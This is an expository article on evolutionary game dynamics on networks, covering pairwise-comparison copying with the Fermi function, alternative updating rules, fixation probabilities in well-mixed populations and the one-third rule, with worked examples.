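# Pairwise comparison and imitation on networks: how copying rules and population structure decide which strategies spread

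## Games on networks and the spread of strategies by copying

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population when a behaviour's payoff depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it into biology in the 1970s. They dropped the assumption, made in the game theory of the time, that players are rational and reason about what other rational players will do. Instead, each individual has a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe two ways this can happen. Successful individuals can leave more offspring, who inherit the strategy, or other individuals can see the success and imitate it.

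In most real populations, individuals meet and copy only some of the others. A bacterium competes with the cells beside it, and a person learns from friends and colleagues. The simplest models leave this out and assume a well-mixed population, in which anyone can meet and copy anyone. Network models include it by specifying who is in contact with whom. When contacts are limited, whether a strategy spreads depends on the shape of the network and on exactly how individuals copy.

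### The population and the game

The population has a fixed number of individuals, N, each at one position in a network. Ties connect neighbours, and an individual's degree is its number of neighbours. Ties can differ in weight. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) uses the weight of a tie to set both how often two individuals play together and how readily a strategy passes between them. A well-mixed population is the special case of a complete network, where everyone is everyone else's neighbour.

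Each individual holds one of two strategies, and neighbours play a game whose payoffs fit in a two-by-two matrix. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, use the traditional letters for the payoff to the player named on the left:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Defector | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The order of the four numbers determines the kind of game. If T > R > P > S, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. If R > T and P > S, it is a coordination game, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself, as in choosing which side of the road to drive on. If T > R and S > P, it is a coexistence game, in which each strategy is the best reply to the other, so both tend to persist.

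Most results on networks concern a simple prisoner's dilemma called the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector does neither. So R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. With b = 5 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 5. Switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff by exactly c, whatever the partner does, which makes the game much easier to analyse than most.

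### One time step

Under pairwise comparison, the copying rule at the centre of this subject, the population changes by at most one individual at a time. A time step runs as follows, much as Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, set it out:

1. Everyone plays the game with all their neighbours. An individual's payoff is its average over those games.
2. Chance picks one individual, the learner, who may now change strategy. Each individual has the same probability, 1/N, of being the learner.
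3. The learner picks one of its neighbours at random as a role model.
4. The learner compares the two payoffs and copies the role model's strategy with a probability that rises with the role model's advantage. Otherwise it keeps its own.

Then the next step begins, with new payoffs if anything has changed.

Six individuals form a ring, each with two neighbours. Individuals 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, individuals 4, 5 and 6 defect, and again b = 5 and c = 1. Individual 2 has two cooperating neighbours and averages 4. Individual 3 has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, so it averages (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Individual 4 gets 5 from individual 3 and nothing from individual 5, so it averages 2.5. Individual 5 has two defecting neighbours and averages 0.

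Suppose defector 4 is the learner and cooperator 3 is the role model, whose payoff is lower by 1. The usual copying probability is the Fermi function, 1/(1 + exp(−β × (role model's payoff − learner's payoff))), where β sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 1, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.27. With the roles reversed, the cooperator copies the defector with probability 0.73. The ring has two such boundaries, and a given learner and role model are selected with probability 1/6 × 1/2. In this time step, the cooperators gain a member with probability 4.5%, lose one with probability 12.2%, and otherwise stay the same in number.

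Individual 2, a cooperator, has the highest payoff on the ring, but this does not help cooperation spread, because both its neighbours already cooperate and no defector ever compares itself with it. Copying can change strategies only at the boundary between blocks, where the defector's payoff exceeds the neighbouring cooperator's by (b/2) − (b/2 − c) = c. Raising b from 5 to 50 would leave that difference at 1, as long as each block has at least two members. Clustering brings cooperators together, but under this rule the defector at the boundary collects as much benefit as the cooperator beside it.

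The model could also use accumulated payoffs, summing over all games instead of averaging. On the ring, this would double every payoff, which has the same effect as doubling β. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, point out that the choice between summing and averaging only rescales the strength of selection on any network where all individuals have the same degree. Where degrees differ, the choice can change which strategy wins.

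### Why one strategy ends up with everyone

Copying can only reproduce strategies that somebody already holds. If all six individuals on the ring defect, they can only copy defectors, so nothing will change without new mutations or experiments. The same is true when everyone cooperates, and mathematicians call such states absorbing.

A mixed population on a connected network eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. While both strategies remain, some cooperator has a defector for a neighbour. There is some chance, perhaps tiny, that this defector copies the cooperator, that another defector does so in the next step, and so on until no defectors remain, which takes at most N − 1 copyings. This chance is never below some fixed positive number while the population is mixed, so such a run will eventually occur unless defection takes over first. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation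 probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, state as an axiom that at least one individual must be able to spread its strategy to the whole population through events that have positive probability in every state. The Fermi function satisfies this axiom because a learner sometimes copies a role model who is doing worse. A rule that never allowed this could leave a population stuck in a mixture.

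The argument does not establish how long the wait will be. Traulsen and Hauert note that in coexistence games the average time grows exponentially with population size, so the wait can be so long that the eventual outcome has little practical meaning.

Because the population is certain to end up uniform, the natural quantity to calculate is the probability of reaching each uniform state. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that everyone ends up with it when it starts with a single individual, usually at a random position, and all the others hold the rival strategy. In the literature, ρ_C denotes this probability for a cooperator invading defectors, and ρ_D for a defector invading cooperators.

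### Neutral drift and the strength of selection

Even a strategy that earns poor payoffs can take over by luck. At β = 0, payoffs have no influence, and a learner copies its role model with probability 1/2, whoever the role model is. This case is called neutral drift, and it is the baseline for comparing all the others.

The baseline is the probability that a newcomer at a random position takes over under neutral copying. It is 1/N in a population of N individuals, or 1% in a population of 100. If each individual starts with its own label and the labels spread by neutral copying, a single label eventually remains, so the chances of the N starting positions add up to 1 and average 1/N on every network. The chances of individual positions can differ. McAvoy and Allen call a position's neutral chance its reproductive value, which is higher for well-connected positions under pairwise comparison.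 From a mixed start, the neutral chance that cooperation takes over is the sum of the reproductive values of the cooperators' positions. On the symmetric ring with three cooperators out of six, that is one half.

The parameter β is the selection strength, which many papers write as δ, s or w. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 on the ring raises the cooperators' chance of gaining a member in the time step above from 4.5% to 7.9%, and lowers their chance of losing one from 12.2% to 8.7%. Defectors still have an advantage, but the outcome now depends mostly on chance. When β is very large, the learner nearly always copies a better-off role model and almost never a worse-off one.

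Much of the theory assumes weak selection, meaning that β is so close to zero that only its first-order effect counts. Wang and Su justify this by saying that many things besides the game influence an individual's overall success. Another reason is that the general problem is too hard. A population of N individuals with two strategies has 2^N possible configurations, more than 10^30 for N = 100. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no fast general method exists for deciding which strategy succeeds on a given network at arbitrary selection strength, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Under weak selection, the question reduces to solving a manageable set of linear equations.

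### Two tests of success

Selection is commonly said to favour cooperation in two different senses. In the first, ρ_C is greater than 1/N, so selection helps a lone cooperator take over more often than it would by chance. In the second, ρ_C is greater than ρ_D, so cooperators replace defectors more easily than the reverse.

Suppose new strategies appear so rarely that each newcomer either dies out or takes over before the next arrives. The population then alternates between universal cooperation and universal defection. Let ρ_C be the probability that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors, and ρ_D the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. If newcomers of both kinds are equally frequent, the switches in the two directions balance when the time in the cooperative state multiplied by ρ_D equals the time in the defecting state multiplied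 by ρ_C. The population therefore spends a share ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) of its time cooperating, which is more than half in the long run if ρ_C > ρ_D.

A strategy can be more likely to reach fixation than its rival and still be less likely to do so than a neutral newcomer. Suppose three individuals are all neighbours, β is again 1, and they play a coordination game in which two A players earn 3 each, two B players earn 2 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. A lone A earns 0 while each B averages 1, so the next change of strategy eliminates A with probability 0.73. If A does gain a second member, the two As average 1.5 and the last B earns 0, so the next change is more likely to eliminate B. Together, these probabilities give a lone A a fixation probability of 0.23, compared with 0.14 for a lone B. Both are below the neutral value of one third, so selection works against either newcomer. But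 A's fixation probability is higher than B's, and with rare mutations the population would spend about 62% of its time with everyone playing A.

In coexistence games, both strategies can have fixation probabilities above 1/N, because each does well while it is rare. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* calls this case "instability" and the case in which both fall below 1/N "bi-stability". A report that selection "favours" a strategy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it is based on.

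Maciejewski and colleagues show that the two tests agree for the donation game under weak selection. With averaged payoffs, this is because exchanging cooperators and defectors everywhere in the network reverses the sign of every payoff difference without changing its size. To first order, selection therefore changes ρ_C and ρ_D by equal and opposite amounts, so cooperation either passes both tests or fails both. Maciejewski and colleagues also warn that newcomers arising through copying errors may appear more often at some positions than at others, and that both tests may need correcting for this on networks with unequal degrees.

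### Genes, habits and the origins of the model

The mathematics of pairwise comparison can describe genetic inheritance as well as social learning, so the individuals need not be people or able to learn. In the genetic interpretation, strategies are inherited traits, and the role model's offspring replaces the learner. In the social interpretation, the learner survives and adopts the role model's strategy. Allen and Nowak treat the two together, with payoff representing reproductive rate or survival in the genetic case and the likelihood of being imitated in the social case.

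In the social reading, an individual only has to notice who is doing better. But people sometimes work out a good reply to what others are doing even if nobody around them has tried it, which pure copying rules out. People also do not always learn from those they deal with. A shopkeeper trades with customers but may take ideas from other shopkeepers. Allen and Nowak model this with two networks over the same population, one for playing and one for copying.

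The random process behind the model comes from population genetics. In *Random processes in genetics* (1958), Moran modified an earlier model by Sewall Wright so that births and deaths happen one at a time and generations overlap. In what is now called the Moran process, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. According to *Evolutionary regime transitions in structured populations*, Maruyama adapted the process to subdivided populations, and Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak later developed a version for general networks.

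In the early 1990s Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where each site adopted the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, with no element of chance. Depending on the payoffs, cooperators or defectors could take over, or the two could coexist in fixed or constantly shifting patterns. Cooperators survived by forming clusters, which they cannot do in a well-mixed population. In 2005 Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak combined networks and chance in one model and found that some networks amplify the advantage of a fitter newcomer while others suppress it, and that the winner of a game can depend entirely on the network.

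The first exact results for games were for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbors. In 2016, Allen and colleagues extended them to any weighted network under weak selection. Wang and Su apply the same framework to games among whole groups, and *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) adds social comparison to it.

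## How a learner decides whether to copy

In pairwise comparison, a learner needs to know only its own payoff, one neighbour's payoff and that neighbour's strategy. It can decide whether to copy without knowing the payoff matrix, its other neighbours' payoffs, or what it would earn after switching.

A learner is chosen at random, and then a role model is chosen at random from the learner's neighbours. On an uneven network, this order gives well-connected individuals more influence. Suppose one individual has five neighbours who have no other contacts. On average, each of the six is the learner in one time step out of six. But the central individual is the role model in five steps out of six, and each of the others in only one step out of 30. Well-connected positions therefore have a higher reproductive value even when payoffs don't affect copying.

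### The Fermi function

With π_r for the role model's payoff and π_l for the learner's, the Fermi function sets the probability of copying at

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_r − π_l)))

Its values for three payoff differences are:

| Role model's payoff minus learner's | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.475 | 0.269 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |

The odds of copying, p/(1 − p), equal exp(β(π_r − π_l)). Each one-unit increase in π_r − π_l multiplies the odds by e^β, which is about 1.1 at β = 0.1, 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 10.

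The probability of copying depends only on the product of β and the payoff difference, so a value of β means little unless you know the scale of the payoffs. A difference of 0.1 at β = 10 gives the same probability, 0.731, as a difference of 1 at β = 1. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff doesn't change this probability. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) points out that adding a constant does change the results under the Moran rule.

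When β is small, p is approximately 1/2 + β(π_r − π_l)/4, and at β = 0 it is 1/2, which gives neutral drift. In the limit of large β, the learner always copies a role model with a higher payoff and never one with a lower payoff. As Traulsen and Hauert note, a tiny advantage then has the same effect as a huge one. This limit also needs a rule for ties. The formula gives 1/2 for equal payoffs at every β, while *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2013) has the learner keep its strategy in this limit unless the role model did strictly better. On a grid with only a few possible payoffs, ties between cooperators and defectors can be common enough for the choice of rule to matter.

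### From statistical physics to copying

The function is named after the Fermi–Dirac distribution, which gives the probability that a particle occupies a state of a given energy. In physics, β is an inverse temperature. Weak selection (small β) therefore corresponds to a hot system, in which random motion outweighs differences in energy.

The economist Lawrence Blume used a choice rule of this form in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), but the players in his model don't copy each other. At random moments, a player on a grid works out what each action would earn against its neighbours' current play, then chooses an action with a probability that rises with its payoff. *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (2017) calls this the logit rule and stresses that it allows new strategies to appear spontaneously. On the ring of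 three cooperators and three defectors from the previous section, individual 5 has two defecting neighbours, so it can never become a cooperator by copying them. Under the logit rule at β = 1, it would choose cooperation with probability 0.27, because cooperating would earn it 1 less than defecting.

The two kinds of rule can produce opposite outcomes. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, a sequel to Blume (1993), removes the noise, so players always choose the best reply to their neighbours. Suppose that in a coordination game two A players earn 4 each, two B players earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. A single A player starts on a grid of Bs, where everyone has four neighbours. Each B beside the A player earns 3 in total and would earn 4 by switching, so it switches when its turn comes. Blume proved that in such a game a lone A player converts the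 whole grid with probability 4/5, and fails only if its own turn comes before any of its neighbours' turns. With copying and very strong selection, the lone A player always disappears. It earns 0 while the Bs around it earn 3, so no B copies it and it eventually copies one of them.

In 1998 the physicists Szabó and Tőke used the function for copying in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. Their players compare total payoffs, and a noise level K, which permits "irrational choices", replaces 1/β, so their K = 0.1 corresponds to β = 10. They chose the rule partly because it suited the approximation method they wanted to apply. It also required less intelligence from the players than Nowak and May's rule, in which everyone finds the highest scorer in the neighbourhood.

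The noise changed what happened on the grid. Under Nowak and May's deterministic rule, small groups of defectors could sit in fixed positions among cooperators indefinitely. In Szabó and Tőke's simulations such groups wandered about, and could merge, split or vanish. Cooperators could then take over the whole grid even when defecting against a cooperator paid somewhat more than mutual cooperation. (Players in this model also played against themselves, which helps cooperators.)

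The name "pairwise comparison" comes from *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006), which applied the function to well-mixed populations and used β to cover the range from neutral drift to strict copying of the better-off in a single model. In that version, two individuals are drawn at random and either may replace the other. In *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), only the first individual can change, which is the version used here. In a well-mixed population, this halves the speed of the process but leaves the chances of takeover unchanged, because gains and losses slow down equally. For the rule on networks, *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) cites both Szabó and Tőke and a 2007 paper by Traulsen and colleagues.

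McAvoy and Hauert also derive the Fermi function without physics. They convert each payoff π into a fitness f = exp(βπ), which is always positive, and let the learner copy with probability f_r/(f_r + f_l), the role model's share of the pair's combined fitness. Dividing the numerator and denominator by f_r gives the Fermi function.

### Other copying probabilities

*Evolutionary game theory* attributes the popularity of the Fermi function to its being easy to analyse. Other functions are just as plausible as descriptions of copying. At a boundary on the ring, the Fermi function at β = 1 gave 0.73 for the cooperator copying the defector and 0.27 for the reverse. Three alternatives give different answers:

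- **Linear copying.** The probability is 1/2 for equal payoffs and changes in proportion to the difference. At its strongest setting, it runs from 0 to 1 over the range of possible differences. The largest difference in this game is 6, so the two probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42.
- **Proportional imitation.** The learner copies only a role model who is doing better, with a probability proportional to the advantage. If an advantage of 6 makes copying certain, the cooperator copies the defector with probability 0.17, and the defector never copies the cooperator.
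- **Copy-if-better.** The learner copies whenever the role model is doing better, by however little. The probabilities are 1 and 0.

Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, examined how much such differences matter. They let the copying probability be any function g(βΔ), where Δ is the role model's payoff advantage, and required that g never falls as Δ rises and that g(0) is above zero. In a well-mixed population, takeover depends only on how likely a strategy is to gain a member compared with losing one. That ratio is g(βΔ)/g(−βΔ), which for small β is approximately

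1 + βΔ × 2g′(0)/g(0)

where g′(0) is the slope of the function at equal payoffs. The shape of g therefore enters only through the number 2g′(0)/g(0), which rescales the selection strength. For the Fermi function, this number is 1. For the linear rule on the ring game it is 1/3, so under weak selection the linear rule has the same effect as the Fermi function with β a third as large. Wu and colleagues found that, after this rescaling, the chances of takeover agree up to terms in β².

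Reluctance to copy can strengthen selection. Wu and colleagues discuss the function 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ + α)), in which a positive α makes learners slower to change. With α = 2, a learner copies an equally successful role model only 12% of the time instead of 50%, but a larger share of the copying follows payoffs. The rescaling number is 1.76, so weak selection acts more strongly than under the ordinary Fermi function.

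Proportional imitation and copy-if-better fall outside this result because g(0) is zero. Under both rules, learners never copy a role model who earns less, so even a tiny payoff advantage fixes the direction of change, and there is no limit in which chance dominates. On the ring, defectors at the boundary always earn more than the cooperators beside them, so cooperation would be certain to die out under either rule. The function 1/(1 + exp(−(βΔ)³)) is another exception. It lets learners sometimes copy a role model who earns less, but its slope is zero at equal payoffs, so selection first has an effect at order β³.

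### Death-birth, birth-death and imitation updating

The result of Wu and colleagues concerns well-mixed populations. On networks, they note, the choice of updating rule can be crucial: death-birth updating can favour cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where birth-death updating never does. McAvoy and Hauert define these two rules alongside pairwise comparison and imitation updating. With f_i = exp(βπ_i) as the fitness of individual i, the four rules are:

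- **Pairwise comparison.** The learner i copies its role model j with probability f_j/(f_i + f_j), as above, and otherwise keeps its strategy.
- **Death-birth updating.** Chance picks a learner i with probability 1/N. It gives up its strategy and takes that of neighbour j with probability f_j divided by the total fitness of i's neighbours.
- **Imitation updating.** Chance picks a learner i with probability 1/N. It takes the strategy of neighbour j with probability f_j divided by the total fitness of i and all its neighbours. It keeps its own strategy with probability f_i divided by the same total.
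- **Birth-death updating.** Chance picks a role model j with probability f_j divided by the total fitness of the population. Its strategy then passes to one of its neighbours, each with the same probability.

The last two columns of the table give the probability, under each rule, that the cooperators on the ring gain or lose a member in one time step when b = 5, c = 1 and β = 1.

| Rule | Chosen first | Payoffs that count | Can the learner keep its strategy? | Gain | Loss |
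|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Learner, at random | Learner's and one neighbour's | Yes | 4.5% | 12.2% |
| Death-birth | Learner, at random | All neighbours', without the learner's | Only if the chosen neighbour shares it | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Imitation | Learner, at random | Learner's and all neighbours' | Yes | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| Birth-death | Role model, by fitness | Everyone's in the population | Only if the role model shares it | 5.0% | 13.7% |

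The population, game and selection strength are the same in every row, but cooperators are more likely to grow in number under two of the rules and to shrink under the other two, because the rules differ in who competes with whom. Under death-birth updating, the learner's own payoff is ignored and its neighbors compete to be copied. When defector 4 is the learner, the competitors are cooperator 3, who earns 1.5, and defector 5, who earns nothing. When cooperator 3 is the learner, they are cooperator 2, who earns 4, and defector 4, who earns 2.5. In both cases the cooperator has the higher payoff.

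Cooperator 2's high payoff has no effect under pairwise comparison and doesn't help cooperation spread under birth-death updating either. Cooperator 2 is the role model in 61% of time steps, but only other cooperators can copy its strategy. Imitation updating lies between death-birth updating and pairwise comparison, because all the neighbours' payoffs count, but the boundary defector's own payoff also makes it more likely to keep its strategy.

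### Comparing payoffs with an opponent

A learner may know only the payoffs from its latest game. It then decides whether to copy its opponent by comparing their two payoffs. In pairwise comparison, by contrast, both players' payoffs come from games with all their neighbours. Using only the latest game removes most of the benefit of having cooperative neighbours.

In the donation game, such a comparison can change a strategy only when a cooperator has met a defector. The cooperator has lost c and the defector has gained b, so the difference is always b + c. With b = 5 and c = 1, the difference is 6, and at β = 1 the cooperator copies the defector with probability 0.998. Under ordinary pairwise comparison on the ring, the difference at the boundary was only c. Raising b now makes cooperators more likely to switch, because the benefit they provide goes to the defector they are compared with.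 Clustering slows the spread of defection by making mixed meetings rarer, but the defector still earns more in each one.

Under this rule, a strategy spreads if it earns more than its opponent, even if it earns little. Suppose a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to make its opponent lose 3. Doing so always lowers the player's own payoff, but it puts the player 2 ahead of an opponent who doesn't do the same, so that opponent tends to copy. In the coordination game from the previous section, a mismatched pair earns nothing, so an A player and a B player always tie. The learner then copies with probability 1/2, and neither strategy has an advantage, although two A players earn 3 each and two B players earn only 2 each.

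The opponent's strategy may also be hard to identify. In a single donation game the strategy is the action, but in repeated games it can be a plan that depends on what both players did before. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) notes that an opponent may be unable to infer such a plan from play. Copying then probably involves errors, which would introduce new strategies.

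### Learning from one's own rewards

A strategy that works well for the role model may not work well for the learner. McAvoy and Hauert consider cooperators who differ in strength: some provide larger benefits or give up less to provide them. Offspring can inherit both the strategy and the strength, while an imitator acquires only the strategy. When individuals differ in this way, the genetic and social interpretations of an updating rule are no longer mathematically the same.

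Even among identical individuals, copying the better-off can lower a learner's own payoff. Suppose two players can each put 1 into a pot, which is then tripled and split equally. A player who contributes gets back 1.5 from that contribution, a net gain of 0.5 whatever the other player does. But if only one contributes, the contributor gains 0.5 and the free-rider gains 1.5. A contributor who copies the better-off player would then stop contributing, even though a learner who compared the two actions would see that it gains more by contributing.

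Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) generalise this contrast in *The Cooperation Ceiling*. Under what they call "extrinsic" rules, such as Fermi copying and the Moran process, individuals respond to others' payoffs. Under "intrinsic" rules, individuals compare their own payoff with a target or with what a different action would have earned them. Foster and colleagues prove that extrinsic rules limit how often players cooperate in games where defectors out-earn cooperators, and show that intrinsic rules can exceed this limit. Their populations are well-mixed, so the proof does not cover cooperators who cluster on a network.

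Reinforcement learning needs even less information about others. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, compare it with copying, mostly using a method called Q-learning. The individual keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, where the situation might be what both players did in the last round. It usually takes the action with the highest score and occasionally tries one at random. After receiving a reward Π and arriving in a new situation s′, it updates the score:

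new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (Π + γ × highest Q in s′)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience displaces old, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If the old score is 2, the reward is 5, the best score in the new situation is 4, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.5, the new score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.5 × 4) = 2.5.

Unlike a player using pairwise comparison, a Q-learner can try an action that none of its neighbours uses, and it can give up a reward now for a better situation later. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma studies that Zheng and colleagues review, cooperation becomes common when players give weight to both past experience (low α) and the future (high γ), and defection prevails when they disregard either. In one of the studies, network structure supported cooperation among Q-learners only when they played with and learned from overlapping sets of neighbours.

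Zheng and colleagues favour reinforcement learning partly because people can often see what others do but not what they earn. They also cite an experiment in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategy choices. The other 38% is unexplained, which does not show that people use Q-learning. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the basic principles of Q-learning have not been tested directly in experiments, and that other models of adaptive learning may produce the same behaviour. They regard copying and reinforcement learning as complementary, and several of the models they review combine Q-learning with the Fermi rule or mix other kinds of learning. These models often produce the most cooperation at an intermediate mixture.

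## The chance of takeover when anyone can copy anyone

In a well-mixed population all positions are alike, so the state of the population is the number of individuals who hold each strategy. Ten individuals with two strategies have 1,024 possible arrangements on a network, but only 11 distinct states if anyone can copy anyone. This makes it possible to calculate the chance of takeover exactly at any selection strength.

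### From single steps to the chance of takeover

Call the strategies A and B, and let j be the number of A-players. The payoffs keep their letters from the first section, with A in the cooperator's place: an A-player earns R from another A and S from a B, while a B-player earns T from an A and P from another B. Nobody plays against themselves, so each A-player has j − 1 partners of its own type, while each B-player has j partners who play A. An A-player's average payoff minus a B-player's is therefore

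Δ_j = [R(j − 1) + S(N − j) − Tj − P(N − j − 1)]/(N − 1)

The number of A-players rises by one if the learner is a B, the role model is an A, and the learner copies. Under the Fermi function, the probability of this is

up = (N − j)/N × j/(N − 1) × 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ_j))

It falls by one if an A-player copies a B:

down = j/N × (N − j)/(N − 1) × 1/(1 + exp(βΔ_j))

A B is as likely to consider copying an A as the reverse, so those factors cancel when we divide one probability by the other. What remains simplifies to

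down/up = exp(−βΔ_j)

If A-players earn 1 less than B-players and β = 1, the number of A-players is 2.7 times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one, however many of each there are.

Now let φ_j be the chance that A takes over from a state with j A-players. After one time step there are j + 1, j − 1 or still j of them, so φ_j is the average of the chances from those three states, weighted by their probabilities. Rearranging that equation gives

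φ_(j+1) − φ_j = exp(−βΔ_j) × (φ_j − φ_(j−1))

Each extra A-player thus improves A's prospects by the previous improvement multiplied by down/up. With no A-players the chance is 0, so the first improvement is φ_1 itself. The second is φ_1 × exp(−βΔ_1), the third is φ_1 × exp(−β(Δ_1 + Δ_2)), and so on. The N improvements together take the chance from 0 to 1, so they add up to 1. Solving for φ_1, the fixation probability ρ_A of a single A-player, gives the formula that Traulsen and Hauert derive:

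ρ_A = 1/(1 + Σ exp(−β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k))), with k running from 1 to N − 1

The same argument gives the chance for a single B-player among As:

ρ_B = ρ_A × exp(−β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_(N−1)))

In the three-player coordination game from the first section, Δ_1 was −1 and Δ_2 was 1.5. At β = 1, the formula gives a takeover chance of 1/(1 + e + e^(−0.5)) = 0.23 for a lone A and 0.14 for a lone B, as before. At β = 0, every exponential is 1, so ρ_A is 1/N.

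### Ten individuals playing the donation game

In the donation game, a cooperator receives benefits from the j − 1 other cooperators, while a defector receives them from all j. The cooperator also pays the cost. Cooperators therefore trail defectors by

c + b/(N − 1)

in every mixed state. With N = 10, b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 1.33. A larger benefit makes it wider, because each cooperator helps everyone except itself: at b = 30 the gap would be 4.33. In a large population the second term vanishes and the gap is just c.

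Because the gap is constant, down/up is always exp(1.33β), and the sum in the formula is a geometric series:

ρ_C = (exp(1.33β) − 1)/(exp(13.3β) − 1)

The table compares this exact result with the weak-selection estimate, which keeps only the first-order effect of β and here equals 0.1 − 0.6β. Under neutral drift, all the entries would be 0.1.

| β | Single cooperator takes over | Weak-selection estimate | Single defector takes over |
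|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 0.0000045 | −0.5 | 0.736 |

The weak-selection estimate is accurate at β = 0.01, a fifth too low at β = 0.1, and not a valid probability at β = 1. A single comparison at β = 1 is still quite noisy, since a defector copies a cooperator 21% of the time. But taking over requires a net gain of nine members against the same disadvantage, so a moderate bias in each step becomes a very large one overall. The estimate is reliable only when the product of β, the payoff difference and the population size is small.

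Starting with more cooperators is often not enough for cooperation to take over. When half the population cooperates at the start, the probability of takeover is 0.34 at β = 0.1 and 0.0013 at β = 1. Even with nine cooperators and one defector, the probability at β = 1 is only 0.26.

Traulsen and Hauert point out that a game with a constant payoff difference has the same fixation probabilities as a contest between types of fixed fitness. At β = 1, a lone cooperator here is as likely to take over as a mutant in the Moran process whose fitness is always 26% of everyone else's. In most other games, the payoff difference changes as a strategy spreads and may change sign.

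### The one-third rule

In a coordination game, a strategy does badly while it is rare and well once it is common. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) gives an example from yeast: cells that produce the enzyme invertase gain from it only when producers exceed a critical frequency. In a large population, the two strategies earn the same when the share of A-players is

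x* = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P)

Selection pushes A towards extinction when A's share of the population is below x* and towards takeover when it is above x*. A lone A-player starts below x*, so A can take over only if chance fluctuations carry its share past that point. Under weak selection in a large population, a lone A-player is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer if x* is below 1/3, a result known as the one-third rule.

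The reason is visible in the exact formula. For small β it becomes

ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × [(N − 1)Δ_1 + (N − 2)Δ_2 + … + Δ_(N−1)]

The payoff difference when A is rare counts most, because Δ_1 appears in every sum of the exact formula while Δ_(N−1) appears in only one. A newcomer always has to pass through the early states, and most attempts at takeover end there. With these weights, the average share of A-players is one third in a large population. Traulsen and Hauert put it in terms of meetings: during an invasion, an A-player meets its own type one third of the time on average and the other type two thirds of the time. Selection therefore helps A to invade if it earns more than B in that mixture, or

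R + 2S > T + 2P

Comparing A with B instead of with a neutral newcomer gives a different threshold. The ratio ρ_B/ρ_A depends on the sum of the payoff differences, in which every state counts equally and the average share is one half. So A has a higher fixation probability than B if x* is below 1/2, that is, if R + S > T + P. Economists call such a strategy risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy.

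Suppose two B-players earn 2 each and a mismatched pair earns nothing. The table shows how the fixation probabilities change as the payoff of two A-players rises, when N = 100 and β = 0.001. A neutral newcomer would have a 1% chance of taking over.

| Payoff of two A-players | x* | Single A takes over | Single B takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94% | 1.02% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.96% | 0.98% |
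| 3 | 0.40 | 0.98% | 0.94% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.02% | 0.88% |

In the two middle rows, selection works against both newcomers, since whichever strategy is established has the advantage of numbers. For A to beat a neutral newcomer, two A-players must earn more than twice as much as two B-players. In this game that threshold applies at any population size. In general a small population shifts it slightly, and Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, give the exact condition:

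R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4)

For large N, this reduces to the one-third rule.

### Limits of the one-third rule

"Weak selection in a large population" combines two limits, and their order matters, as Sample and Allen (2016) prove for the Moran process in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*. If β goes to zero first, so that Nβ stays small, the one-third rule holds. If N goes to infinity first, a lone A-player is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer only if A does at least as well as B while rare, which requires S ≥ P. In a coordination game S is always less than P, so A never meets this condition, however high its payoff would be once common. The condition for A to have a higher fixation probability than B is the same in either order.

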